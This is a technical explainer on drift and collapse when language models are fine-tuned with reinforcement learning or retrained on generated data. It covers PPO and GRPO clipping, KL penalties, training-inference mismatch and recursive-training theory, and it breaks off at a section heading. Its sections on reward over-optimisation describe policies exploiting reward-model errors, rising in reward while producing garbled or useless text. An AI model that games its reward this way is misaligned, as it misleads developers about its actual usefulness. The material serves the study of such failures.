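# Drift and collapse in repeatedly trained language models, and how divergence from the base model is detected

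## What drift and collapse mean in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning further trains a language model that has already learned from a large body of text. Developers fine-tune a model so that it follows instructions, answers in a certain style or solves problems more reliably. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides this work into stages: imitating example answers, then training on human preferences, then reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check.

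The base model is the model before the fine-tuning in question, whether it was only pretrained or had already gone through earlier stages of fine-tuning. Drift is the growing difference between the base model's output distribution and that of the model being trained. Fine-tuning is meant to cause some drift, since a model whose outputs never changed would have learned nothing. Collapse is a loss of reward, fluency or variety from which a training run does not recover by itself.

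### One training step

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given the text so far, the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, which has about 32,000 entries in the LLaMA models. Software draws one token from those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the process. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a two-token response with probabilities 0.5 and 0.2 has a probability of 0.1. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) treats this as a chain of decisions in which the text so far is the state and the next token is the action. The model is then a policy, the rule that gives each action its probability, and "policy" is now the usual name for a model in reinforcement learning.

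A reinforcement learning step starts with generation: the policy produces one or more responses, or rollouts, to each prompt in a batch. Next comes scoring. The score, or reward, comes from a program that checks the answer or from a reward model, a second network that predicts which answers people would prefer. The training software then turns rewards into advantages. An advantage is how much better or worse a response scored than the average that serves as its yardstick. Last comes the gradient step. For each sampled token the software works out how a small change in every parameter of the network would alter the token's log-probability, weights the result by the advantage A, and averages:

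g = average of A × ∇ log p(token | text so far)

The parameters then move a short way along g. Tokens from responses with positive advantages tend to become more probable, and tokens from the others less probable. The changed policy generates the next batch, so it supplies its own training text. If it starts to produce repetitive responses, it then trains on them, which can reinforce or discourage the repetition depending on how they score.

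### PPO and GRPO

Generating text is slow, so it is tempting to take many gradient steps on one batch. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, found that doing this naively often produced destructively large updates. Their method, PPO, alternates between sampling a batch and taking several passes over it, with an objective that stops rewarding large changes:

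L = average of min( r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

Here r is the importance ratio, the probability the current policy gives a token divided by its probability under the policy that generated it:

r = p_now(token | text so far) / p_old(token | text so far)

At the start of each round, r equals 1. With ε at 0.2, a typical value, a token with a positive advantage brings no further gain once r passes 1.2, and a token with a negative advantage brings none once r falls below 0.8. If r has moved in the harmful direction, the minimum keeps the full penalty. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) points out that clipping limits the incentive to move but does not bound the ratio itself. Because all tokens share the same parameters, updates for other tokens can still push a ratio outside the clipping range.

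PPO needs a second network, often about as large as the policy, to estimate the average reward used to calculate the advantage. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO, which does not need this network. The policy answers the same question several times, and each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one of four responses is right and earns 1 while the rest earn 0, the right one gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the rewards contribute nothing to the gradient.

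GRPO keeps PPO's clipped objective and subtracts a penalty for distance from a reference model, which is a frozen copy, usually of the model at the start of the run. In the *DeepSeekMath* run, the policy took only one update per batch of rollouts. The probability ratio was therefore still 1 when the gradient was computed, so clipping gave no protection even though it was part of the objective.

### Divergence, entropy and gradient norm

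KL divergence is the average log-ratio of two models' probabilities, taken over text sampled from the first. For a policy p and a base model b:

KL(p ‖ b) = average, over text y sampled from p, of log p(y) − log b(y)

*On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) notes that the KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions agree, and that it changes when the models swap places. If the policy gives two possible tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the base model gives each 0.5, the divergence is 0.37 when sampling from the policy and 0.51 when sampling from the base model. Nobody can average over all possible texts, so in practice researchers estimate the divergence from samples, and their choice of estimator affects the result.

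Entropy is how spread out the next-token probabilities are. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) describes it as the flatness of the policy. Summing over every token v in the vocabulary:

H = − Σ p(v | text so far) × log p(v | text so far)

Four equally likely tokens give an entropy of log 4, about 1.39, and the entropy is close to zero when the model is nearly certain of one token. Low entropy can be desirable, as after "2 + 2 =", where only one answer is correct.

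The gradient norm is the length of the gradient vector g at a training step, a single number computed from millions or billions of components:

‖g‖ = √(g₁² + g₂² + … + gₙ²)

The gradient norm measures the size of a proposed parameter change before the learning rate scales it down, so it is not a distance between models. *Beyond Precision* (2026) treats the norm as a mixture of signal and noise. The signal should shrink as the policy fits its training data, so a norm that keeps rising late in a run is suspicious. A gradient explosion is a rise in the norm far above its usual range, often within a few steps.

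### Three distances

Reports of unstable runs often describe how far the policy has moved without specifying the reference point. At least three reference points are possible, and a run can score well against one and badly against another.

| Distance | What it compares | When it is zero |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the base model | the current policy and the model at the start of fine-tuning | before the first update |
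| Policy lag | the current weights and the slightly older weights that generated the data | just after the generating software receives the current weights |
| Training-inference mismatch | the generating software and the training software, at equal weights | only if both compute exactly the same numbers |

Training-inference mismatch arises because most systems generate text with one program, built for speed, and compute gradients with another. The two programs round and add numbers in different ways, so the same weights yield slightly different probabilities. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compares the log-probabilities both programs assign to one sentence of a mathematics answer from Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model. At most positions they nearly coincide. But after "The problem states", the generating program chose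 "that", while the training program gave the highest probability to a colon and a line break. In another of the paper's runs, the average gap was small, but the worst tokens differed by about 1 in log-probability, a factor of 2.7 in probability.

Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, separate lag from mismatch exactly. Let q be the generating program's probability for a token, p_old the training program's probability at the generator's weights, and p_now its probability at the current weights:

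log p_now − log q = (log p_now − log p_old) + (log p_old − log q)

The first bracket is the policy lag and the second is the numerical gap. In their 40-step runs on two small models, the numerical gap stayed roughly constant, but the lag compounded because the bias it left in one update enlarged the next lag. Li and colleagues use "training-inference mismatch" for the whole left-hand side, whereas *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch* uses the term only for the gap at equal weights. The narrower sense is more useful because copying weights to the generator more often fixes lag but not rounding. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same distinction with two ratios, the "update ratio", which PPO's clip handles, and the "mismatch ratio", which needs a separate correction.

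Neither quantity measures distance from the base model. A thousand small updates, each well inside the clip range, can move the model far from the base if they point in the same direction. Zhang and colleagues note that "reference" can mean either a fixed starting model or the policy from the previous iteration, which adds to the confusion. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a variant that replaces the reference model with the current policy at the start of each round. The logged divergence then drops to zero, but the distance from the base model does not change.

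### Three failures

**Slow drift into odd or narrow text.** Lambert stresses that the reward is at best a proxy for what developers want. A policy can keep increasing its reward after its text has stopped improving. Manning's *Regularization*, a textbook chapter on restraining this process, lists the usual symptoms: repeated text, switches of language, too many special characters, and mathematical reasoning that readers can follow but that reaches a badly wrong answer. The text may also stay fluent but become narrower, as entropy falls and responses to the same prompt grow more alike.

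Successful training also lowers entropy, so telling collapse apart from ordinary learning takes some care. *Long-MDR*, a 2026 paper on training research agents, counts a fall in entropy as collapse only when it is sustained and the reward has also stopped rising, which seems sensible. The causes are disputed. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) cites earlier work that attributes collapse to clipping, network architecture or training dynamics, and proposes another possible cause, the gradual build-up of variance.

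In a **sudden breakdown with large gradients**, a run that looked healthy loses its reward or accuracy over a short stretch. *Beyond Precision* describes mathematics runs on Qwen3 models whose validation accuracy collapsed around step 300, just as the gap between the probabilities computed by the generating program and the training program began to widen. *LongCat-Next* (2026), a report on a model that handles several media, traces many breakdowns to a few tokens, or even one, with a probability above 0.4 in the generating program and as low as 0.01 in the training program. In its runs, the number of responses containing such tokens rose together with the gradient norm and entropy. Entropy rises sharply in this kind of breakdown, whereas it falls during slow narrowing.

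Large gradients are typical of this failure, but they do not always appear first. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch* reports a GRPO run in which the reward was falling well before the gradient norm spiked.

**Loss of rare content over generations.** Models can lose rare content when each one trains on data generated by the one before it, even without a reward or an unstable gradient. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, distinguish an early stage, in which the models lose information about the tails of the original distribution, from a late stage, in which the output bears little resemblance to the original and often has much less variance. The main cause is sampling. A phrase with a probability of 1 in 2,000 has about a 61% chance of not appearing in 1,000 independent draws. If the phrase doesn't appear, a model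 that fitted those draws perfectly would give it a probability of zero, and no later generation could recover it from generated data alone. Real language models don't fit their data perfectly, so they may not lose the phrase completely.

### Names, and two meanings of "iterative"

"Policy collapse" usually refers to performance failing during a reinforcement learning run, and "model collapse" to loss over successive generations of models, but usage of both terms varies. In *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) annotated 28 papers by hand and found eight definitions of model collapse. One of them, the disappearance or blurring of whole clusters in the data, is also called "mode collapse", and another, the loss of rare cases, is also called "coverage collapse".

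Different definitions of collapse can lead researchers to opposite conclusions about the same result. Schaeffer and colleagues describe an image-generation experiment in which the error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The team that ran it called this collapse, because their definition included any increase in error. A second team concluded from the same figure that collapse had been avoided, because their definition required the error to grow without limit. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) also finds no general definition in the field, and *The Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* (2026) reports a continuing debate about the extent of the damage.

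Practitioners also use their own terms. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a book about failed training runs, has chapters on advantage collapse, entropy collapse, strategy collapse and routing collapse. "Generator decay" fairly describes a text generator that gets worse as training continues, but it is not an established term, so searching for it will miss most of the research.

"Iterative" training is ambiguous too. It can mean many gradient steps in one run, where the weights carry every change forward, or many generations of models, each of which produces the training data for the next. In the language-model experiment of Shumailov and colleagues, every training cycle starts from a pretrained model, so errors pass between generations through the generated text. *DeepSeekMath*'s iterative GRPO is closer to one long run, because it keeps training the same policy from round to round while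 updating the reward model and the reference model. Evidence about thousands of gradient steps is therefore poor evidence about ten generations, and vice versa.

### Kinds of evidence

Research on these failures includes theory, measurement, controlled experiments, case reports and comparative trials. A proof is certain if its assumptions hold. Shumailov and colleagues prove that a bell curve repeatedly refitted to a fixed number of its own samples ends with zero variance, but this does not show how closely a language model resembles a bell curve. Measurements track quantities such as divergence and reward through a run. They can show that these quantities move together, as the counts in *LongCat-Next* do, but not which causes the other to change.

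*Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch* reports a controlled experiment that replaced the generating program with one that exactly matched the training program and held everything else fixed. This supports a causal claim for the models and tasks it tested. Case reports such as Verma's show what a failure looks like in practice, but they are a poor guide to how common such failures are, because nobody knows how many uneventful runs went unreported.

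Schulman and colleagues compared training with clipping, with KL penalties and with neither on seven simulated robotics tasks, using three random seeds for each. Clipping at 0.2 scored best. Their policies were networks with two layers of 64 units, so the ranking may not hold for a language model.

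## What theory predicts about drift and large gradients

Theoretical work on drift and collapse answers fairly narrow questions: where reinforcement learning would end up if it ran until its objective could improve no further, how large the gradient of a single step can become, and how quickly samples lose variety when each model learns only from its predecessors' samples. The derivations are short, but each needs assumptions that real training only partly meets.

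### The optimum with and without a penalty

Suppose each possible response y to a prompt has a fixed reward R(y), and training can choose any probability distribution p over responses. The average reward is then Σ p(y) × R(y). A weighted average can't exceed its largest value, so the maximum puts all the probability on the best-scoring response, or shares it among several if they tie. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this outcome distribution collapse. It doesn't require a faulty reward or poor exploration. Even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, the optimal model would give the same answer every time, barring ties, because this objective doesn't reward variety.

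The usual remedy subtracts β times the KL divergence from the base model b:

J = Σ p(y) × R(y) − β × KL(p ‖ b)

To find the best p, define a second distribution, p*:

p*(y) = b(y) × exp(R(y)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ b(y) × exp(R(y)/β)

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives R(y) = β log p*(y) − β log b(y) + β log Z. With this in place of R(y), the terms in b cancel and the objective becomes

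J = β log Z − β × KL(p ‖ p*)

Z does not depend on p, and a KL divergence is never negative, so J is highest exactly when p equals p*. Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian updating, with the base model as the prior and exp(R/β) as the evidence. A response with zero probability under the base model also has zero probability under p*. For any two other responses, the odds between them change by a factor of exp(reward difference / β), regardless of what other responses are possible.

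The result depends strongly on β, as a small example shows. Suppose the base model produces plain text with probability 0.9, good text with probability 0.0999 and garbled text with probability 0.0001. The reward model scores plain text 0, good text 1 and, by mistake, garbled text 5.

| | Reward | Base model | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0 | 90% | 75.9% | 23.4% | 0.002% |
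| Good | 1 | 9.99% | 22.9% | 19.2% | 0.01% |
| Garbled | 5 | 0.01% | 1.3% | 57.3% | 99.99% |
| Average reward | | 0.10 | 0.29 | 3.06 | 5.00 |
| KL from base | | 0 | 0.12 | 4.8 | 9.2 |

Garbled text is rare at β = 1 but makes up most of the output at β = 0.5. It is 9,000 times less likely than plain text under the base model, but the reward term exp(5/β) exceeds 9,000 once β falls below about 0.55. As β falls, the share of good text rises and then drops almost to zero, while the average reward climbs throughout. Someone watching only the reward would see steady improvement, but the change does show up in the divergence from the base model.

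These figures describe the end of training, not how long it takes to get there. At the start, garbled text appears about once in 10,000 responses, so a batch of 1,024 has roughly a 10% chance of containing any. Until a garbled response appears, the mistaken 5 has no effect on the gradient. A run could therefore look healthy for a long time and then change quickly. The derivation also assumes p can be any distribution, but a network may be unable to represent p*.

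Korbak and colleagues note that in earlier experiments, reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, which their account does not explain. The formula does yield this relation in the simple case where the rewards of the base model's responses follow a bell curve. If the curve has standard deviation s, the optimum raises the average reward by s²/β at a divergence of s²/(2β²), so the gain equals s × √(2 × KL). Real rewards may not follow a bell curve, though, and a training run may not be at the optimum.

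### Heavy-tailed rewards

In the example the reward could not exceed 5, so a large enough β kept garbled text rare. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, examine what happens when there is no ceiling. They write the reward as R = V + X, where V is the response's true usefulness and X is the reward model's error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential:

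P(R > t) × exp(ct) → ∞ as t grows, for every c > 0

With such a reward, a policy can earn as much as it likes while staying as close to the base model as it likes. The proof constructs the policy. Pick a high threshold t and raise the total probability of responses scoring above t to 10/t, keeping their relative proportions. Each of them earns more than t, so the average reward goes up by about 10 or more. The KL divergence this costs is approximately

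(10/t) × log( (10/t) / P(R > t) )

If the reward is heavy-tailed, with P(R > t) = 1/t³, the required KL divergence is about 0.15 at a threshold of 1,000 and 0.0003 at a threshold of a million. If it is light-tailed, with P(R > t) = exp(−t), the required divergence stays near 10 at both thresholds, because −log P(R > t) grows as fast as t. In the earlier formula, a heavy-tailed reward makes Z infinite for every β, so no penalty strength produces an optimum.

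Kwa and colleagues apply the construction to language models, where the reward depends only on the finished text. If usefulness is light-tailed, its average in the limit is no higher than the base model's, even though the reward can grow without bound. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

Theory also gives a favourable result. If usefulness V and error X are both light-tailed and independent of each other, and V has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty makes the average usefulness of the optimal policy grow without bound. This result depends heavily on independence. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which the error averages zero at every level of usefulness but varies only among mediocre responses. Selecting for an extreme reward then selects for error, and usefulness ends up at the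 base average. The three-text example also breaks the independence assumption, since its only error belongs to garbled text.

Kwa and colleagues tested whether rewards are heavy-tailed in two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens and, for Starling, 16,000 responses generated by Llama 7B-chat. The rewards looked light-tailed, apart from an ambiguous result for Starling on random strings. They also searched for token strings that Starling scored unusually high. A policy that used the best one 1% of the time would diverge from the base model by about 13 and gain less than 0.03 in reward, which is very little for that much divergence. The search covered a tiny part of the possible strings, so it can't rule out better ones.

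A bounded reward, such as the 0 or 1 from a program that checks answers, rules out the heavy-tailed case, but the failure in the table occurred even though every reward there was bounded. The heavy-tail theorem also proves only that bad policies with a small divergence exist, not that gradient training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think reward and divergence would more likely both grow under an ordinary penalty. They are more pessimistic about a fixed cap on the divergence, under which usefulness would probably end up near the base model's level.

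### How ratios and gradients grow

Sudden breakdowns depend on the size of individual updates, which the optimum leaves open. In PPO and GRPO, one sampled token contributes

r × A × ∇ log p(token | text so far)

to the gradient, where r is the importance ratio and A the advantage. GRPO's advantage has a limit. In a group of G responses it cannot exceed √(G − 1) in size, which is 3.9 for sixteen.

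The last factor combines the effect of the network's parameters on its logits, the raw scores that are converted into probabilities, with the effect of the logits on the sampled token's log-probability. The derivative of that log-probability is 1 − p for the sampled token's own logit, where p is the token's probability, and minus the corresponding token's probability for each other logit. The length of this vector of derivatives is close to zero for a nearly certain token and between 1 and √2 for a very rare one. A policy that starts sampling many unlikely tokens therefore tends to produce larger gradients even when every importance ratio is 1. This is consistent with the runs in *LongCat-Next*, where gradient norm and entropy rose together. But the vector's length cannot explode either, which leaves the importance ratio and the parameters' effect on the logits as possible sources of exploding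 gradients. Most of the theory concerns the ratio.

Small differences in token probabilities compound over a response, because the probability ratio for the whole response is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If the current policy gives each token 1.002 times the probability that the generating policy gave it, the ratio for a response of 2,000 tokens is 1.002^2000, or about 54. With 0.998 per token, it is about 0.018.

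The arithmetic assumes that all the gaps have the same sign. Independent random errors of about 0.002 would mostly cancel, typically changing the ratio by a factor of only about 1.09. The ratio also averages exactly 1 over text from the generating policy, so at most one response in 54 can have a ratio of 54 or more. A batch of 1,024 could still contain up to about 19 such responses on average, and they could dominate the gradient.

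Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning*, give a reason to expect gaps in one direction. They model the numerical difference between the generating program and the training program as a small error in each logit, never larger than e. For a token with probability p, the resulting gap in log-probability is at most about

2 × e × (1 − p)

With e at 0.01, the limit is 0.0002 for a token with a probability of 0.99 and 0.0198 for one with a probability of 0.01, so rare tokens are more vulnerable. Selection also adds a systematic bias. When an error raises a rare token's probability in the generating model, the model samples that token more often, so the rare tokens in the training data are disproportionately those whose probabilities are too high.

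The predicted bias per rare token is on the order of the variance of the logit errors. Errors with a standard deviation of 0.01 give a bias of about 0.0001, which would take thousands of rare tokens to matter. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the bias is a hundred times larger. The prediction assumes that the errors are independent across tokens and equally large, which may not be true of rounding errors in a real network.

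### The gap in PPO's clip

PPO's clip is supposed to keep ratios from doing damage, and for one combination of ratio and advantage it does nothing. With ε at 0.2, the cases outside the clipping range are:

| Advantage | Ratio | Effect of the clip | Size of r × A in the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | above 1.2 | stops the gradient | zero |
| Positive | below 0.8 | none | below 0.8 × A |
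| Negative | below 0.8 | stops the gradient | zero |
| Negative | above 1.2 | none | no limit |

If a token has a ratio of 50 and an advantage of −1, PPO uses the smaller of 50 × (−1) and 1.2 × (−1), which is −50. The token's gradient is 50 times as large as it would be at a ratio of 1, and it pushes the token's probability down. Liu and Chen (2026) work through the same four cases in *All-Quadrant Bounded Clipping GRPO* and find that only this one is unbounded.

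The gap is not a recent discovery. *Reinforcement Learning for High-dimensional Continuous Control in Biomechanics* (2019) describes it in a study of simulated muscles and closes it with an upper limit on the ratio for negative advantages. *Mastering Complex Control in MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), on training agents to play a team-based video game, proposes what became known as dual-clip PPO. For negative advantages, it replaces the usual objective with

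max( min( r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A ), c × A )

where c is a constant above 1. With c at 3, the token in the example contributes a constant −3 to the objective and nothing to the gradient.

A token with a negative advantage can have a high ratio even though training pushes its probability down. Updates for other tokens can push the probability back up, and stale data can have the same effect. Another cause arises in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their sub-networks. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* that a tiny numerical difference can change which sub-networks process a token, making its probability jump.

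GRPO has the same gap as PPO, but the gap probably affects it more. PPO's second network estimates an advantage for each token, so a useful token seldom gets a large negative one. GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage. Liu and Chen illustrate this with two responses that share their first eight tokens and differ only in the last. One response is right and the other wrong, so the shared tokens get opposite advantages. Such errors average out over many samples, but in a single update they can strongly suppress a good reasoning step, and a high ratio multiplies the suppression.

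The probability ratio is also a poor guide to how much the policy has changed. A token that goes from 0.001 to 0.002 has a ratio of 2, far outside the clipping range, although only 0.1% of the probability has moved. A token that falls from 0.9 to 0.75 has a ratio of 0.83, which is inside the range, although 15% of the probability has moved. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this criticism of clipping in general, arguing that it restrains rare tokens too much and likely ones too little.

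The gap can't explain every explosion. The tokens that *LongCat-Next* identifies as the cause can be 40 times as probable in the generating program as in the training program. Their ratio, training over generating, is then 0.025, which is too small for the gap to apply. These tokens do harm because they appear far more often than the training program's probabilities warrant. *Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning* predicts an error in the same direction for rare tokens. Explaining this harm requires an analysis of bias.

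### Bias and variance

If training uses text from q as though it came from p, its average gradient is wrong. Li, Xu and colleagues give the exact error, here with y for a whole response:

bias = average, over y sampled from p, of ( q(y)/p(y) − 1 ) × R(y) × ∇ log p(y)

A response that q produces 40 times too often counts 40 times as much as it should. Weighting each sampled response by p(y)/q(y) would remove this bias, but the weights can vary enormously and make the gradient erratic.

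Li and Liu (2025), in a series of blog posts, explain the consequences with a standard result about gradient ascent. Let g be the true gradient, η the learning rate and L a limit on how fast the gradient changes as the parameters move. The expected improvement from one step is at least

η‖g‖² + η (g · bias) − (Lη²/2) × ( ‖g + bias‖² + variance )

If the bias points far enough against g, the first two terms sum to a negative number and the guarantee fails at every learning rate. The variance term shrinks with the square of η, so a smaller learning rate always restores the guarantee when variance is the problem, but progress slows. If the variance is 99 times ‖g‖² and there is no bias, the best learning rate and the guaranteed gain are both a hundredth of their noise-free values. Li and Liu describe bias as pushing the optimiser towards the wrong solution and variance as bringing it to a halt.

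*Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* splits the mean squared error of a corrected gradient into the squared bias plus the variance divided by n, the number of independent token contributions. A larger batch therefore reduces the variance term but not the bias. Because tokens in the same response are correlated, the effective n can be much smaller than the token count.

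Li and Liu measure the two problems with different distances. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability:

TV = ½ Σ |p(y) − q(y)|

The bias is at most 2 × TV × the largest possible contribution from a single response. For the variance they use the χ²-divergence, which is exactly the variance of the importance ratio:

χ² = Σ p(y)²/q(y) − 1

Total variation and χ² can disagree widely. Suppose a response has probability 0.01 under p and 0.0001 under q, and the other responses keep the same relative probabilities. The total variation is only 0.0099, but χ² is 0.98 because the rare response has a weight of 100 when it appears. Someone who monitored only total variation would miss the risk of an occasional huge gradient.

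Li and Liu show that correcting whole responses is unbiased, because averaging (p/q) × f over q gives Σ q × (p/q) × f = Σ p × f, the average over p. This requires only that q can produce everything p can. However, the variance can grow like (1 + χ²)^T, where χ² is now the largest value for a single token and T is the number of tokens. For 2,000 tokens, this factor is about 7 when χ² is 0.001 and about 440 million when χ² is 0.01. Li and Liu favour capping the weights, which reduces the variance but adds some bias.

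PPO corrects each token separately, which avoids the product, but each token's ratio adjusts only for the choice of that token. Li and colleagues, who separated policy lag from numerical error in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch*, divide the bias into a prefix term for the text before the token, a token term, and a continuation term for the text after it, which helped determine the reward. When the mismatch is small, all three terms are proportional to it, and a per-token ratio does not remove the prefix and continuation terms. *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026) also finds that a single action's ratio does not correct the whole trajectory, and that clipping can distort the gradient further.

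Li and Liu estimate that the remaining bias grows on the order of the square of response length. They consider it tolerable when the only mismatch comes from parameter updates, which clipping can limit, and dangerous when software differences add to that mismatch. The series grew out of a September 2025 post by Liu, Li and colleagues (2025). The maintained version of that post corrects several of the original derivations, so the rates are better treated as rough orders of growth than as predictions for a particular run.

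### Refitting a model to its own samples

A model that learns from its predecessor's samples faces sampling error in another form. In the simplest version, the model is a bell curve with variance σ². Someone draws n samples from it, fits a new bell curve by maximum likelihood, draws n samples from that one, and so on. The maximum-likelihood variance is the average squared distance from the samples' own mean. On average the samples lie σ² from the true mean in squared distance, but their own mean misses the true one by σ²/n, and the fit does not count that part. Hence

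expected new variance = σ² − σ²/n = σ² × (1 − 1/n)

After k generations, the expected variance is σ² × (1 − 1/n)^k, where σ² is the original variance and n is the number of samples per generation. With 100 samples per generation, about 37% of the original variance (0.99^100) remains after 100 generations.

Dividing by n − 1 instead of n removes this bias but doesn't prevent the collapse. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) proves that the variance still goes to zero in essentially every run, although its average over all runs stays constant. This happens because each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor. A variance that grows by half in one generation and halves in the next ends at 75% of where it began, even though 1.5 and 0.5 average 1. A few runs with a very large variance keep the average up while the variance in a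 typical run shrinks. The same effect worsens the collapse under maximum likelihood, where a typical run retains about 13% of its variance after 100 generations of 100 samples, compared with an average of 37%.

*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (Xu, He and Cheng, 2025) finds an even sharper contrast when the mean is known and only the variance is fitted. After k generations, the average squared error of the fitted variance is ((1 + 2/n)^k − 1) × σ⁴, which grows without limit, yet the probability that the fitted variance is close to zero approaches 1. This counts as collapse whether the term means growing error or lost diversity, but for almost opposite reasons, because the growing error comes from the rare runs in which the fitted variance becomes large.

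#### How fast the samples must increase

Xu, He and Cheng also work out how much data would prevent the error from growing. Their main example is a bell curve with a known variance and an unknown mean. Each generation adds an independent error to the mean, so the errors accumulate:

variance of the final mean = 1/n + 1/n₁ + 1/n₂ + …

Here n is the number of real samples at the start, and n₁, n₂, … are the sizes of the generated datasets. If every dataset has size n, the variance after 100 generations is 100 times that of the first fit. If the generated datasets grow linearly, as n, 2n, 3n, the variance after 100 generations is about 6 times that of the first fit, and it keeps rising without limit, but very slowly. The variance stays bounded only if the sizes grow faster than linearly, for example in proportion to t^(1+s) at generation t, for any s > 0. Doubling the data each generation keeps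 the variance at no more than twice that of the first fit.

Xu and colleagues extend the requirement to a broad class of models with a fixed set of parameters. If the fitting method has a substantial bias, the data must grow faster still. If the data grow with the square of the generation number, the variance stays below 2.7 times its starting value, but the hundredth model would need nearly 10,000 times as much data as the first. Doubling the data each generation would become infeasible long before the hundredth model.

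#### From bell curves to words

Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, obtain the same factor for a simple next-token model that learns how often each token followed each context. Variety is the probability that two tokens drawn for the same context differ. Drawing two tokens from a refitted model amounts to picking two of its n training examples, and the two picks are the same example with probability 1/n. The expected variety therefore shrinks by a factor of (1 − 1/n) per generation. Eventually one token has all the probability, and each token's chance of being that token equals its original probability. The expected number of generations until then is at least of order n and at most of order n², and is near n in simulations.

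Suresh and colleagues instead study word frequencies across the whole vocabulary. A word that occurred m times in the original data survives k generations with a probability of at least 1 − exp(−m/k). After 10 generations, this lower bound is 39% for a word seen 5 times and more than 99.99% for one seen 100 times. They conclude that forgetting takes a long time, whereas Seddik and colleagues expect it to be fairly quick.

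The disagreement is mostly about what n stands for. A corpus may contain a common word millions of times, but most particular contexts occur only a few times, and a context with 20 examples loses half its variety in about 14 generations. Neither theoretical model includes learning across contexts. Real language models do learn across contexts, which should slow the loss for rare ones, but neither calculation shows by how much. Both results also assume training on generated data alone. For training that keeps some real data in each round, Seddik and colleagues derive a limit on the generated share below which the model can avoid total collapse, and they recommend using far less generated data than real data.

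Something similar may happen within a single reinforcement learning run, since every batch is a finite sample. If the policy uses a valid method of solving a problem 1% of the time, there is an 85% chance that none of the 16 responses in a group will use it, in which case the rewards in that group cannot reinforce it. *When Sharpening Becomes Collapse* (Fan, Han and colleagues, 2026) argues that finite batches bias learning towards the solutions already sampled and can make the policy collapse onto a few of them. The parallel with refitting is loose, because the reward also affects which responses become more likely.

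### What the proofs leave out

The theory's largest omission about gradient explosions is how the network itself affects gradient size. Liu and Chen prove that with their clip, the gradient from one token stays below A_max × (1 + ε) × G_max, where A_max is the largest advantage and G_max is an upper limit on the length of ∇ log p. They assume that G_max exists and is constant. In a large network it depends on the weights, which change during training, so capping the ratio does not guarantee that the gradient norm will remain low. A large gradient also does not always cause a large step. Many runs rescale an oversized gradient before using it, and the common optimiser Adam divides each update by a running estimate of recent gradient sizes. Most of the derivations above assume plain gradient steps without these adjustments.

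The analysis of numerical errors treats them as noise with fixed properties. *Beyond Precision* disputes this because, in its training runs, the mismatch depended on the model's current weights and shrank when the updates were smaller. If so, a large update can increase the mismatch that distorts the next one. A calculation for one step at a given mismatch leaves out this feedback, and it can't predict at which step a run will fail.

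Many of the results are also upper limits. When a bound becomes too large to be useful for long responses, the theory gives no guarantee there, but the actual error may still be small. The recursion proofs give exact rates or tight ranges, but only for models that are little more than frequency tables or bell curves. These models leave out the pretrained knowledge that each new language model starts with and the filtering that developers apply to generated text, so experiments on language models are needed to determine how far the rates carry over.

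None of these objectives includes a measure of readability. They describe every response, garbled or fluent, only by its probability and reward. The theory can therefore predict that low-probability text will dominate the model's output when the reward model overrates it enough, but not whether that text will be repetitive, in the wrong language, or fluent but false.

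## How distance from the base model is measured and what it predicts

Researchers estimate the KL divergence from the base model by averaging over sampled responses, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10^450 different 100-token responses, too many to sum over. *Lecture 10* of the course that accompanies Lambert's RLHF Book does this in a few lines of code, which generate the tokens, run both models over them, add up each response's log-probabilities under each model, and subtract one total from the other. The lecture adds that practitioners watch the KL curve during training, and that a very large KL usually means a bug or a broken model.

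### The estimators k1, k2 and k3

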